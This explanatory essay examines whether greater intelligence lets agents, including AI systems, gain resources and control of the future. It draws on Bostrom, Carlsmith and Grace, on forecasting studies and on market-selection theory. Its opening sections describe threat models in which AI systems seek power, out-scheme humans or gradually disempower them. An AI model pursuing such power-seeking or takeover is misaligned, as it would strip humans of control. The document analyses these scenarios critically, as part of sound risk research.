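# Does greater intelligence bring more resources, and do resources bring influence over the future?

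## The argument from intelligence to control of the future

The argument from intelligence to control is a line of reasoning in the debate over catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). People who make it start from something familiar, that clever people and well-run organisations tend to do well, and extend it to machines. If engineers build AI systems that think better than humans do, the reasoning goes, those systems will end up with most of the world's resources and so with most of the say over its future. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

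1. More intelligent agents make better decisions.
2. Agents that make better decisions gain more resources than others do.
3. Resources give whoever holds them influence over what happens.
4. So more intelligent agents come, over time, to control the future.

The three premises are general claims about agents, meaning anything that has goals and acts on them, so evidence about investors, armies and firms is as relevant as evidence about AI. All three could be true without any agent gaining control of the future, because the effects could be small. For example, intelligence might improve decisions a little, better decisions might bring slightly more wealth, and wealth might buy some influence.

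What the agents want is a separate question. Most of the large literature on it concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for nearly any final goal, so agents with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they would pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people, for example, but it does not follow that they would rob a bank to get it. These claims all concern whether agents would try to gain power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest form of instrumental convergence and lists an AI agent's success in gaining power as a further assumption. The three premises above are the usual support for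 that assumption. An agent can want power and fail to get it, and it can also accumulate resources without wanting power if it is good at paid work.

### What the terms mean

*Intelligence* is the ability to predict, plan and choose well across many kinds of task. In studies of people, it usually means a score on a cognitive test. It must not mean success, because if "intelligent" meant "good at getting what one wants", the conclusion would be true by definition and would tell us nothing about machines. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids this problem by using "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and by expressly setting aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives".

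*Resources* are things useful for many different ends, such as money, land, energy, computing power, weapons and labour. An agent's *influence* is how much the world changes in the direction the agent wants because of what it wants and does. A miser with a fortune in a vault has plenty of resources but very little influence, while the opposite may be true of a president's trusted adviser. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, which is closer to resources than to influence.

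How far do resources guarantee even the possibility of getting one's way? *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a small formal result on this. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent now and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it with more resources. If every old plan is still in the new set, at the same value and no extra cost, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

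where $V$ is the expected value of a plan by the agent's own lights. In words, the best the agent could do is no worse than before. It may also be no better, and the inequality is silent on whether the agent will find the better plan or carry it out well. Outside those conditions the guarantee lapses, since a resource can cost more to get and hold than it returns.

An agent's *edge* is how much faster it gains resources than another agent who starts from the same position. If an heir to a fortune out-earns a clever pauper, we can't tell from this which of them has an edge, because they started with different resources.

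Researchers can seldom measure intelligence, resources or influence directly, so they use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that stands in for the real quantity. They may measure intelligence by test scores, resources by wages, and influence by whether the laws a group favours are passed. Each proxy can mislead. A person may earn a high wage but own almost nothing, and a legislature may pass a law that rich people wanted but that it would have passed without their influence.

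### Bostrom's and Carlsmith's versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this argument in several forms. In the simplest, a short essay titled *Superintelligence* (2009), he attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to brains rather than muscles or teeth. Writers on AI risk often build a whole case on this comparison with other species, and AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects examples ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). This version argues directly from cognitive ability to control and omits the intermediate step, in which agents compete for resources.

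*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. It argues that improving these skills tends to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to reach its goals. Resources serve almost any goal once technology is mature enough to turn raw matter and energy into whatever the agent values, and self-replicating spacecraft would make distant resources easy to collect. A superintelligence, an AI whose reasoning far exceeds that of any human, might therefore be able to use its abilities to gain extreme power and influence.

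Bostrom hedges this argument more than many retellings do. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. One that faces rivals of similar strength may find that expanding isn't worth the resources it takes, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom's boldest conclusions concern a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rival or opposition. The second premise hardly matters in that case, because a singleton does not have to win its resources from anyone.

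Carlsmith begins from a similar picture, in which intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world", and builds an argument on it with six premises. The premises are that (1) by 2070 people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that plan and are strategically aware, (2) they will have strong incentives to do so, (3) systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive systems that do, (4) some deployed systems will seek power with severe effects, (5) this will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans, and (6) that will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later.

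Carlsmith makes the step from intelligence to control mostly in the fifth premise, but partly in the definition of "advanced" capabilities. An AI system has such capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that, done at a high level, grant significant power in today's world: science, hacking, persuasion, and military and business strategy. A system that meets this standard is by definition good at the things that bring power, but the definition leaves open how much power it gets. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial" and says success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own ability. How much money such a system could gain, for instance, would depend on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it met.

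### Sudden takeover and gradual accumulation

The clearest statement of the link between intelligence and control of the future comes from a sceptic, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which catalogues arguments about the future of AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) reconstructs the case for AI risk from years of conversation and reading in order to list its gaps. In this reconstruction, superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad for humans, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. Grace gives two ways they could take control and says the case needs at least one of them.

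On one route, AI destroys humanity quickly. It might do so by designing very powerful technology or by out-scheming everyone, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve AI systems in a fast loop. Or minds only slightly better than ours might hit on a highly destructive idea. Wealth barely matters on this route, because a system that can quickly kill its opponents doesn't need to out-earn them first.

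On the other route, AI systems gradually come to control the future by gathering power and resources, which are more available to them than to the average human because they are far more intelligent. This summarizes the four-line argument, which requires only that the AI systems' advantage persist. It doesn't require a single dominant system or a moment of crisis.

Carlsmith's report distinguishes three kinds of jump in AI capabilities: one that is fast, one that breaks with past trends, and one that leaves a single group far ahead. Its argument for the gradual route relies on none of them. Many AI systems of roughly equal ability, competing and cooperating, could still leave humans with no real say over the future. Carlsmith points out that no single human rules the world either, but this does not make chimpanzees any better off.

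Some defenders picture the gradual route ending with humans and AI systems sharing influence over the future. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 AI Impacts restatement by Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a future that is a compromise between what humans want and what AI systems want (paperclips, in the stock example). The worry is that if the AI systems are much more competent, humans may get hardly any of what they want.

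### Two claims about control over time

Grace grants that intelligence helps in gaining power, but notes that money, social standing, allies, a reputation for being trustworthy, and freedom from discrimination also help, and that AI systems may be short of all of these. The gradual route requires that a difference in intelligence eventually outweigh all these differences in starting position. Grace separates this into two claims, using two characters, Charlotte and David. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even larger share later. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent than David, her share will grow even if he starts with more control.

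The tendency for control to bring more control is easily confused with the tendency for intelligence to win out over starting position, since both are versions of "the strong get stronger". In the case of AI, they work in opposite directions. Humans start with practically all the property, public offices and armies, so the first tendency should maintain or increase the human share of control, while the second should reduce it. Both tendencies can be real, in which case the outcome depends on which is stronger.

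Suppose a group of AI systems starts with a thousandth of the resources everyone else holds, and its resources grow faster than theirs by a constant $d$ per year, compounded continuously. The group catches up after $\ln(1000)/d$ years, which is about 690 years if $d$ is one percentage point, 69 if it is ten, and 14 if it is fifty. If being larger also adds $s$ to the larger party's growth rate, as the claim about control implies, the time becomes $\ln(1000)/(d-s)$. If $s$ is at least as large as $d$, the AI group never catches up, even though it is more intelligent.

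This is also why the meaning of a "substantial" advantage matters. It could mean a higher level of resources, where the smarter agent has, say, a third more than its rival and the ratio stays there. It could mean a faster growth rate, so that the ratio widens every year. Or it could mean eventual dominance, where one party holds nearly everything. Faster growth leads to dominance if it lasts, though this can take a long time, whereas a higher level alone never does. If the AI systems in the example grow ten percentage points a year faster, they need 69 years to draw level and another 46 to hold 99 per cent of the total. So evidence that intelligent agents have more, which is the easiest kind to collect, is weak evidence that they will end up with nearly everything.

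Resources add up to a total that people can divide into shares, but control of the future may not. Grace calls the concept of control vague and doubts that it is zero-sum. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube can both be fully satisfied by a world of red cubes, and they conflict only if there is too little energy to do both. So an AI system's influence could grow a great deal without reducing anyone else's, or every gain could come from someone else's loss, depending on what the parties want and what is scarce.

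Grace knows of no reason to believe either claim about Charlotte and David, and AI Impacts repeated the doubt about intelligence two years later. Grace does not conclude that the claims are false, and still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern. Anyone who relies on the gradual route needs to explain how intelligence yields a lasting advantage, and roughly how large that advantage would be. Critics who point, as Grace does, to the modest pay premium of people with high IQs also need to explain why the pattern would hold for gaps in intelligence far wider than any between humans.

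### More intelligent than whom?

AI Impacts writes that "whether the argument goes through is a quantitative question", and the quantities depend on what the AI is compared with. Superhuman AI is usually measured against the most capable individual person, but few things that shape the world are the work of one individual. Grace observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the arrival of John von Neumann, a scientist famous for his intelligence, did not drastically shorten the work. An AI system somewhat smarter than von Neumann might contribute a great deal to such a project and still be far less capable than the project as a whole. Carlsmith similarly notes that an AI system could outperform the best human workers, even by a wide margin, without outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best technology.

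That technology includes AI. In Grace's example, an autonomous AI artist of 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 using the new image generators. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the autonomous systems, the relevant gap is between an AI agent and a person with AI tools. That gap may be far narrower than the one between the agent and a person alone, but it may still be wide if the tools are clumsy to direct or if needing a human in the loop slows the work. An advantage too small to matter for one generation of AI systems could also become large for the next if developers keep making them more capable, though each task's headroom (the distance between current and best possible performance) limits how far it can grow.

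The number of AI systems matters as much as their quality. Grace reasons that AI systems probably could not take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if together they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. Between these extremes, it matters what the systems are thinking about. All or nearly all of their effort might go to tasks their owners set, and only effort spent on their own aims would help them compete with humans for control.

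## How intelligence improves decisions, and the limits to improvement

The argument starts from the premise that more intelligent agents make better decisions. An agent can decide badly because it never thought of the best option, misjudged where an option would lead, or weighed the results inconsistently, for example by paying for something one day and paying to undo it the next. Intelligence should reduce all three faults. How much it helps is less obvious, but a standard result about selection gives a rough idea.

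Suppose an agent has $n$ options whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $q$ be the correlation between its estimates and the true values. If it takes the option it rates highest, it beats a random pick on average by

$$\text{gain} = q\,\sigma\,m(n),$$

where $m(n)$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve: 1.54 for ten options, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand. A manager who chooses among ten suppliers with $q = 0.5$ gains $0.77\sigma$. Finding ninety more suppliers would raise the gain to $1.25\sigma$, and judging the original ten perfectly would raise it to $1.54\sigma$. But each tenfold increase in options adds less than the one before, and $q$ cannot exceed 1, so a manager who already judges at 0.9 can gain at most another 11 per cent from better judgement. Inconsistent weighing acts like noise in the estimates and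 lowers $q$.

### Cognitive ability and judgement in people

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would come next, and he wondered what the word "expert" could mean (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that their credentials and experience were of little use in predicting which of them would be accurate.

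From 2011 Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran a much larger test, the Good Judgment Project, in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of events in world politics, and the researchers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated with accuracy at about 0.2, which accounts for roughly a twentieth of the variation between forecasters. Political knowledge correlated with accuracy about as strongly, while how often people revised their forecasts correlated far more strongly, at about 0.5.

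Neither number cleanly measures a cause. The volunteers were more intelligent than the general public, and a narrow range of ability shrinks a correlation. People who revise their forecasts often also benefit from later news, and are probably keener to begin with. The evidence on training and teamwork is firmer because the researchers assigned people to them at random. A short course in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and working in a team that shared its reasoning improved it by rather more. The best performers became known as "superforecasters". According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), they scored above about 80 per cent of the population on intelligence tests, and the ordinary volunteers scored above about 70 per cent. That is a difference of about five IQ points.

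Knowledge of a subject can apparently substitute for general forecasting skill. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on them.

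Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, gave 360 people seven decision tasks. People with higher cognitive ability did better on the tasks, and people who did better on the tasks reported fewer mishaps of the kind that follow from bad decisions. This second link held after controlling for cognitive ability, so the tasks measured something that intelligence tests miss. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found across seven studies that brighter students made many classic errors about as often as their peers, including anchoring on an irrelevant number and honouring sunk costs.

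Greater ability modestly improves people's judgement, mostly when combined with effort, method and information. This evidence comes from the narrow range of human ability, so we can infer little from it about an agent far outside that range. An AI system can also have the effort, method and information. For example, it can revise its forecasts every hour.

### Headroom

The task itself may also limit how much greater intelligence helps. Grace points out that nobody knows how much better than humans it is possible to perform in the fields that would matter. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement, but the amount varies by task.

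Some tasks leave almost no room for improvement because people already do them about as well as anyone could. A machine cannot beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. A brilliant designer working at twice the human pace still could not make forks twice as good, because a handle with prongs already does most of what a fork can do. In the formula above, $q$ is close to 1 for these tasks and the options differ little.

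Other tasks, such as planning ahead, leave little room for improvement because they are too hard. If every step offers 30 choices, each further step multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 30, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lets the search look only about two steps further ahead. Methods that discard hopeless branches early do much better than exhaustive search, and a more intelligent agent would presumably find better ones, but for many problems the work still grows exponentially.

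Prediction runs into the same arithmetic in chaotic systems, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Take a weather forecast whose error doubles every two days. If the initial error is $e_0$ and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches $E$, it stays useful for

$$t = 2\log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right) \text{ days.}$$

Halving the initial error adds two days to a forecast, cutting it a thousandfold adds about twenty, and cutting it a millionfold adds about forty. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates from simulations that a tenfold reduction in initial error would extend day-to-day forecasts by up to five days, while the formula gives nearly seven.

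Hurricane forecasting shows how much AI has gained against a limit of this kind. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in September 2026 that the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30 per cent better, at five days, than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and had roughly matched them on storm strength. If errors double every two days, gaining a day makes them about 29 per cent smaller, so gains of this size are to be expected. An extra day matters a lot to a city deciding whether to evacuate, and it is about what conventional weather forecasting used to gain in a decade, according to *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). But these gains give no reason to expect forecasts of individual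 storms a season ahead.

Agents can also make better decisions without making better predictions. A farmer who cannot predict next month's rain can dig a reservoir, and an agent that cannot foresee a crisis can keep reserves and react quickly when one comes. Grace remarks that only slightly more complicated schemes may be feasible before uncertainty overwhelms planning. This applies much more to plans that need every event in a long chain to go right than to plans that leave room for correction.

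Success in a contest depends on being better than the opponent. Grace lists contests among the tasks with plenty of room for improvement, but notes that gains on both sides may cancel out. If incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence lawyers, the verdicts may be the same as before, with both sides having spent more. Better play in a zero-sum contest creates no extra value for the players to share. But a side that falls behind can still lose, and the argument about control of the future is about who falls behind.

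In chess, a lead in skill can quickly make results one-sided. Under the usual Elo formula, a player who leads by $D$ points has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ per game, which is 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points, 91 for 400 and 99 for 800. Beyond that, further skill hardly matters against the same opponent. In contests with more luck or unequal starting positions, the expected score rises more slowly with skill.

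### AI systems against experts at designing experiments

In a few fields, researchers can now measure whether there is room for AI to perform above expert level. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared AI systems with human experts at one part of AI research, deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The researchers wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI system or expert being tested only proposed experiments, and a separate AI system, the same one in every case, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

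The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the AI system needed 20, the system's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would reach the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. The trend is more certain than the size of the multiplier. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

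This is evidence against the view that skilled humans are already near the ceiling, but it is weaker than it might be because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best achievable score is far beyond what experts reach. They had a good reason, which was to keep the test useful as models improve, but the benchmark therefore cannot show how common such tasks are. Speed also improved much faster than quality. When they ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final result with the expert's, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

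Judging from the transcripts, the models gained their advantage by tuning and combining known methods more efficiently than the human experts did. An AI judge sorted 540 of the models' official submissions by originality and found none that contained a structural idea absent from the literature. The same was true of the human submissions, most of which also combined known components. The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured how much scores varied by chance and threw out any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

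The models' advantage also seems to depend partly on getting a quick, trustworthy score after every attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts never attempted this harder version, so their results might have fallen as far.

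The study also directly measured how much room there was for better prediction. The researchers asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Guessing that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale. The researchers reran some of the experiments with different random seeds and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211, since the outcome depends partly on chance. The models have closed about half the gap between these two errors. On the current trend, they would close 90 per cent of it around October 2030, leaving very little to gain from better prediction of this kind.

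The comparison doesn't fully measure the gap between an AI agent and a person with AI tools, for two reasons. First, the experts had an AI system to write their code but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An expert free to consult Opus 5.5 might do about as well as Opus 5.5, or better. Second, the test leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, and it is hard to establish who is right about that. Anthropic built a separate test of this judgement from 92 pairs of research proposals. It kept to cases where experienced researchers tended to agree, but still estimated that a human researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77 per cent of the time.

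### AI systems against expert forecasters

Forecasting world events is closer to the decisions that shape societies, and AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters but not clearly passed them. The latest direct comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), reports on a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Ten professional human forecasters competed against AI bots, which are language models inside programs that search for news and combine several forecasts. The human team beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.935$). In the individual rankings, humans took the top four places and six of the top ten.

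The bots improved abruptly. Their team trailed the humans by between 9 and 20 points in four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with no clear trend, and then by only 1.25 points in spring 2026. According to Metaculus, the teams had 99 questions in common in the spring tournament, and the 95 per cent interval for the bots' score ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The humans did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no ones, though 21 numerical questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

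A second line of evidence is ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues, including Tetlock, introduced in *ForecastBench* (2025). It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one of them had scored slightly better on questions taken from prediction markets.

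Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are being measured against a fixed human record. The firm sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where humans and bots answered the same questions in the same months and also finished close to level.

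It is hard to tell from Brier scores whether parity means that both have reached the ceiling, because even a perfect forecaster would not score zero. If an event has a 91 per cent chance, given everything anyone could know, the best possible forecast is 91 per cent, which over many such events scores about 0.08 on average. Superforecasters' 0.081 could therefore be nearly perfect on one set of questions and mediocre on another. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, suggests that further progress may be hard. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's current price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, human and AI, none reliably beat repeating that price, and 442 did worse. The price may already contain most of what can be known, or it may only be that no one had yet become good enough to improve on it.

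Accuracy on such questions is also not enough for a good decision. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that policymakers need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted a year later thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. For example, bad economies may follow one party's election wins because voters turn to that party when the economy is already failing. Keeping the party out of office would then achieve nothing. To study the difference between what an event predicts and what it causes, the institute is using a computer strategy game in which researchers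 can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the result, which they cannot do with real events.

### Which decisions leave room for a large advantage

The best AI systems have roughly no measured advantage over the best people in making a single careful judgement about a public event some months away, and there may not be much room for improvement. Greater intelligence may likewise add little to choices among a few well-understood options, or to any plan that depends on the detailed state of a chaotic system weeks ahead. A more capable agent could still be right slightly more often, and how much that is worth to someone who can bet repeatedly is a question for the economics of markets.

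Speed and cost leave far more room for improvement. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model does a week of de Neufville's research in half an hour. A person who has time to examine five decisions properly can examine hundreds with such a system. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing time, against $9,123 for a human expert. For the price of one expert attempt, one could buy 32 from the model and keep the best. By the selection formula, that attempt would score about two standard deviations above the model's average, provided that the attempts vary independently and the scores are reliable.

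That proviso is hard to meet outside the laboratory. An agent can benefit from making many attempts when it quickly learns which ones succeeded, as in writing software, designing chips or searching for a drug that binds to a given protein. It benefits much less when each attempt takes years or cannot be repeated. Contests differ in this respect. A trading strategy or a cyberattack can be tried thousands of times against copies of the defences, so these contests could quickly become one-sided. A war or a constitutional crisis happens once, among people reacting to each other with incomplete information, and even a much better strategist would have to act on forecasts that nobody knows how to make.

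## How accurate beliefs accumulate wealth in markets

In a financial market, a trader can use the same skill thousands of times, so a slight advantage in judgement could grow into a large advantage in wealth. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, markets move wealth towards traders with more accurate beliefs. This hypothesis is the clearest formal case for the premise that better decisions win resources, because economists have worked out when it holds and how quickly wealth moves.

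The hypothesis began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. After the Second World War, critics objected that managers lacked the information to do so. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that firms which happened to act like profit maximisers would prosper and expand, whatever their managers knew. In 1964, Paul Cootner made a similar argument about investors. If one group consistently forecast share prices better than the rest, it would accumulate wealth, and its forecasts would have a growing influence on prices.

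Formal proofs came decades later, and they did not all support the hypothesis. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys this work, including Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's result that firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in the end, while firms that follow certain other rules have a chance of lasting for ever. An agent that is excellent at maximising something can therefore still disappear if that something isn't its own survival.

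### A market with two outcomes

In Blume and Easley's main example, either A or B happens in each round, and the true chance of A is always $\rho$, whatever happened before. Traders can buy two assets, one of which pays out if A happens and the other if B happens. Trader $i$ believes the chance of A is $\rho_i$ and never revises this belief. All traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is worth as much to them when they are rich as when they are poor.

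A trader who puts a fraction $\alpha$ of the money on A and the rest on B wants to make

$$\rho_i \ln \alpha + (1-\rho_i)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

as large as possible. (Prices enter too, but only as terms that the trader can't change.) The best choice is $\alpha = \rho_i$, so traders bet in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who gives A a 60 per cent chance puts 60 per cent of the money on A at any price. Gamblers know this as the Kelly rule, and it maximises the expected growth rate of wealth.

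Let $r_i$ be trader $i$'s share of all the wealth. The price of the A asset, $q$, equals the fraction of all the money that traders have put on A:

$$q = \sum_i r_i\,\rho_i.$$

This is an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When A happens, traders split the winnings in proportion to what they bet on A, so trader $i$'s share changes from $r_i$ to $r_i\rho_i/q$. When B happens, it changes to $r_i(1-\rho_i)/(1-q)$.

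These formulas are the same as Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose a statistician has several hypotheses about the chance of A and gives probability $r_i$ to the hypothesis that it is $\rho_i$. After seeing A happen, the statistician would change that probability to $r_i\rho_i/q$. Wealth shares therefore change exactly as the statistician's probabilities would, even though no trader learns anything. Traders who thought the outcome that occurred was likely take money from those who thought it unlikely.

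How fast this happens depends on relative entropy, which measures how far a belief lies from the truth:

$$I(\rho_i) = \rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\rho_i} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho_i}.$$

$I(\rho_i)$ is zero if trader $i$ is exactly right and positive otherwise. The logarithm of the ratio of trader $i$'s wealth to trader $j$'s grows on average by $I(\rho_j) - I(\rho_i)$ per round, which is trader $i$'s edge.

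Grace's two characters fit the model well. Suppose that the true chance is 0.6, that Charlotte believes 0.6 and David 0.5, and that Charlotte starts with 1 per cent of the wealth. The price of A is then 0.501, which is almost entirely David's opinion. If A happens, Charlotte's share rises to 1.198 per cent, and if B happens, it falls to 0.802 per cent. Her edge is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.0201,$$

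or about 2 per cent per round. To draw level, she has to raise the ratio of her wealth to David's 99-fold, which she can expect to do after $\ln(99)/0.0201 \approx 228$ rounds. After 228 more she can expect to hold 99 per cent of the wealth.

If she started with a millionth of the wealth instead of a hundredth, she would need about 686 rounds, which is only three times as many for a start ten thousand times smaller. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock prove a general version of this in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. They score each forecast by the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, so lower totals are better. Over any series of events, the market price's total is at most $\ln(1/w)$ higher than that of a trader who started with a share $w$ of the wealth. This limit is 4.6 for a share of 1 per cent and 13.8 for a millionth. The theorem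 holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

Charlotte's edge matters far more than her starting share, and it shrinks quickly as David's beliefs become more accurate. If he believed 0.58 instead of 0.5, her edge would be about 0.0008, and she would need around 5,600 rounds to catch up with him from a 1 per cent share. For small errors, the edge is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so a rival who is only slightly wrong loses wealth very slowly.

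If no trader knows the true chance, nearly all the wealth goes to the one whose belief is closest to it in relative entropy, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken belief. If two traders are equally far from the truth, neither ever wins for good. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that the wealth of such traders keeps swinging, so that each holds nearly everything at some times and nearly nothing at others. This would happen if David still believed 0.5 and his only rival believed about 0.695. AI systems with equal forecasting skill would therefore not necessarily hold steady shares of the wealth.

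### Patience against accuracy

Traders also spend some of their wealth, and those who spend less have more left to bet. Economists describe patience with a discount factor $\beta$, the value a person puts on a unit of satisfaction next round compared with one now. In the two-outcome market, a trader with discount factor $\beta$ spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of the wealth each round and bets the rest. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*,

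$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - I(\rho_i),$$

and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

Suppose David has a discount factor of 0.99 and Charlotte one of 0.97, so he spends 1 per cent of his wealth each round and she spends 3 per cent. His lower spending raises the logarithm of his wealth relative to hers by $\ln(0.99/0.97) \approx 0.0204$ per round, slightly more than the 0.0201 by which her more accurate beliefs lower it on average. In the long run, Charlotte's share of the wealth therefore falls towards zero, and the price of A settles at the wrong value, 0.5. But David's net advantage is less than 0.0003 per round, so the two are practically tied. If they started with equal wealth, he would need about 16,800 rounds on average to reach 99 per cent of the total, and luck would affect the result more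 than his advantage for far longer than that.

A trader's advantage from accuracy grows with each bet, while the advantage from patience grows only with time, so which matters more depends on how often traders bet. If Charlotte and David spend 3 and 1 per cent of their wealth a year and bet once a year, their advantages nearly cancel. If they bet once a week, Charlotte's accuracy adds about 1.05 a year to the logarithm of her wealth relative to David's, and her higher spending subtracts only 0.02. An agent that finds and makes good bets quickly can therefore spend a much larger share of its wealth than its rivals without falling behind.

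The survival index does not depend on logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. This holds in any economy where total resources stay within fixed limits and no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Starting wealth affects how much a trader's preferences count in the overall allocation (the trader's "welfare weight"), but this adds only a constant to the comparison between traders, while a difference in survival index adds up round after round.

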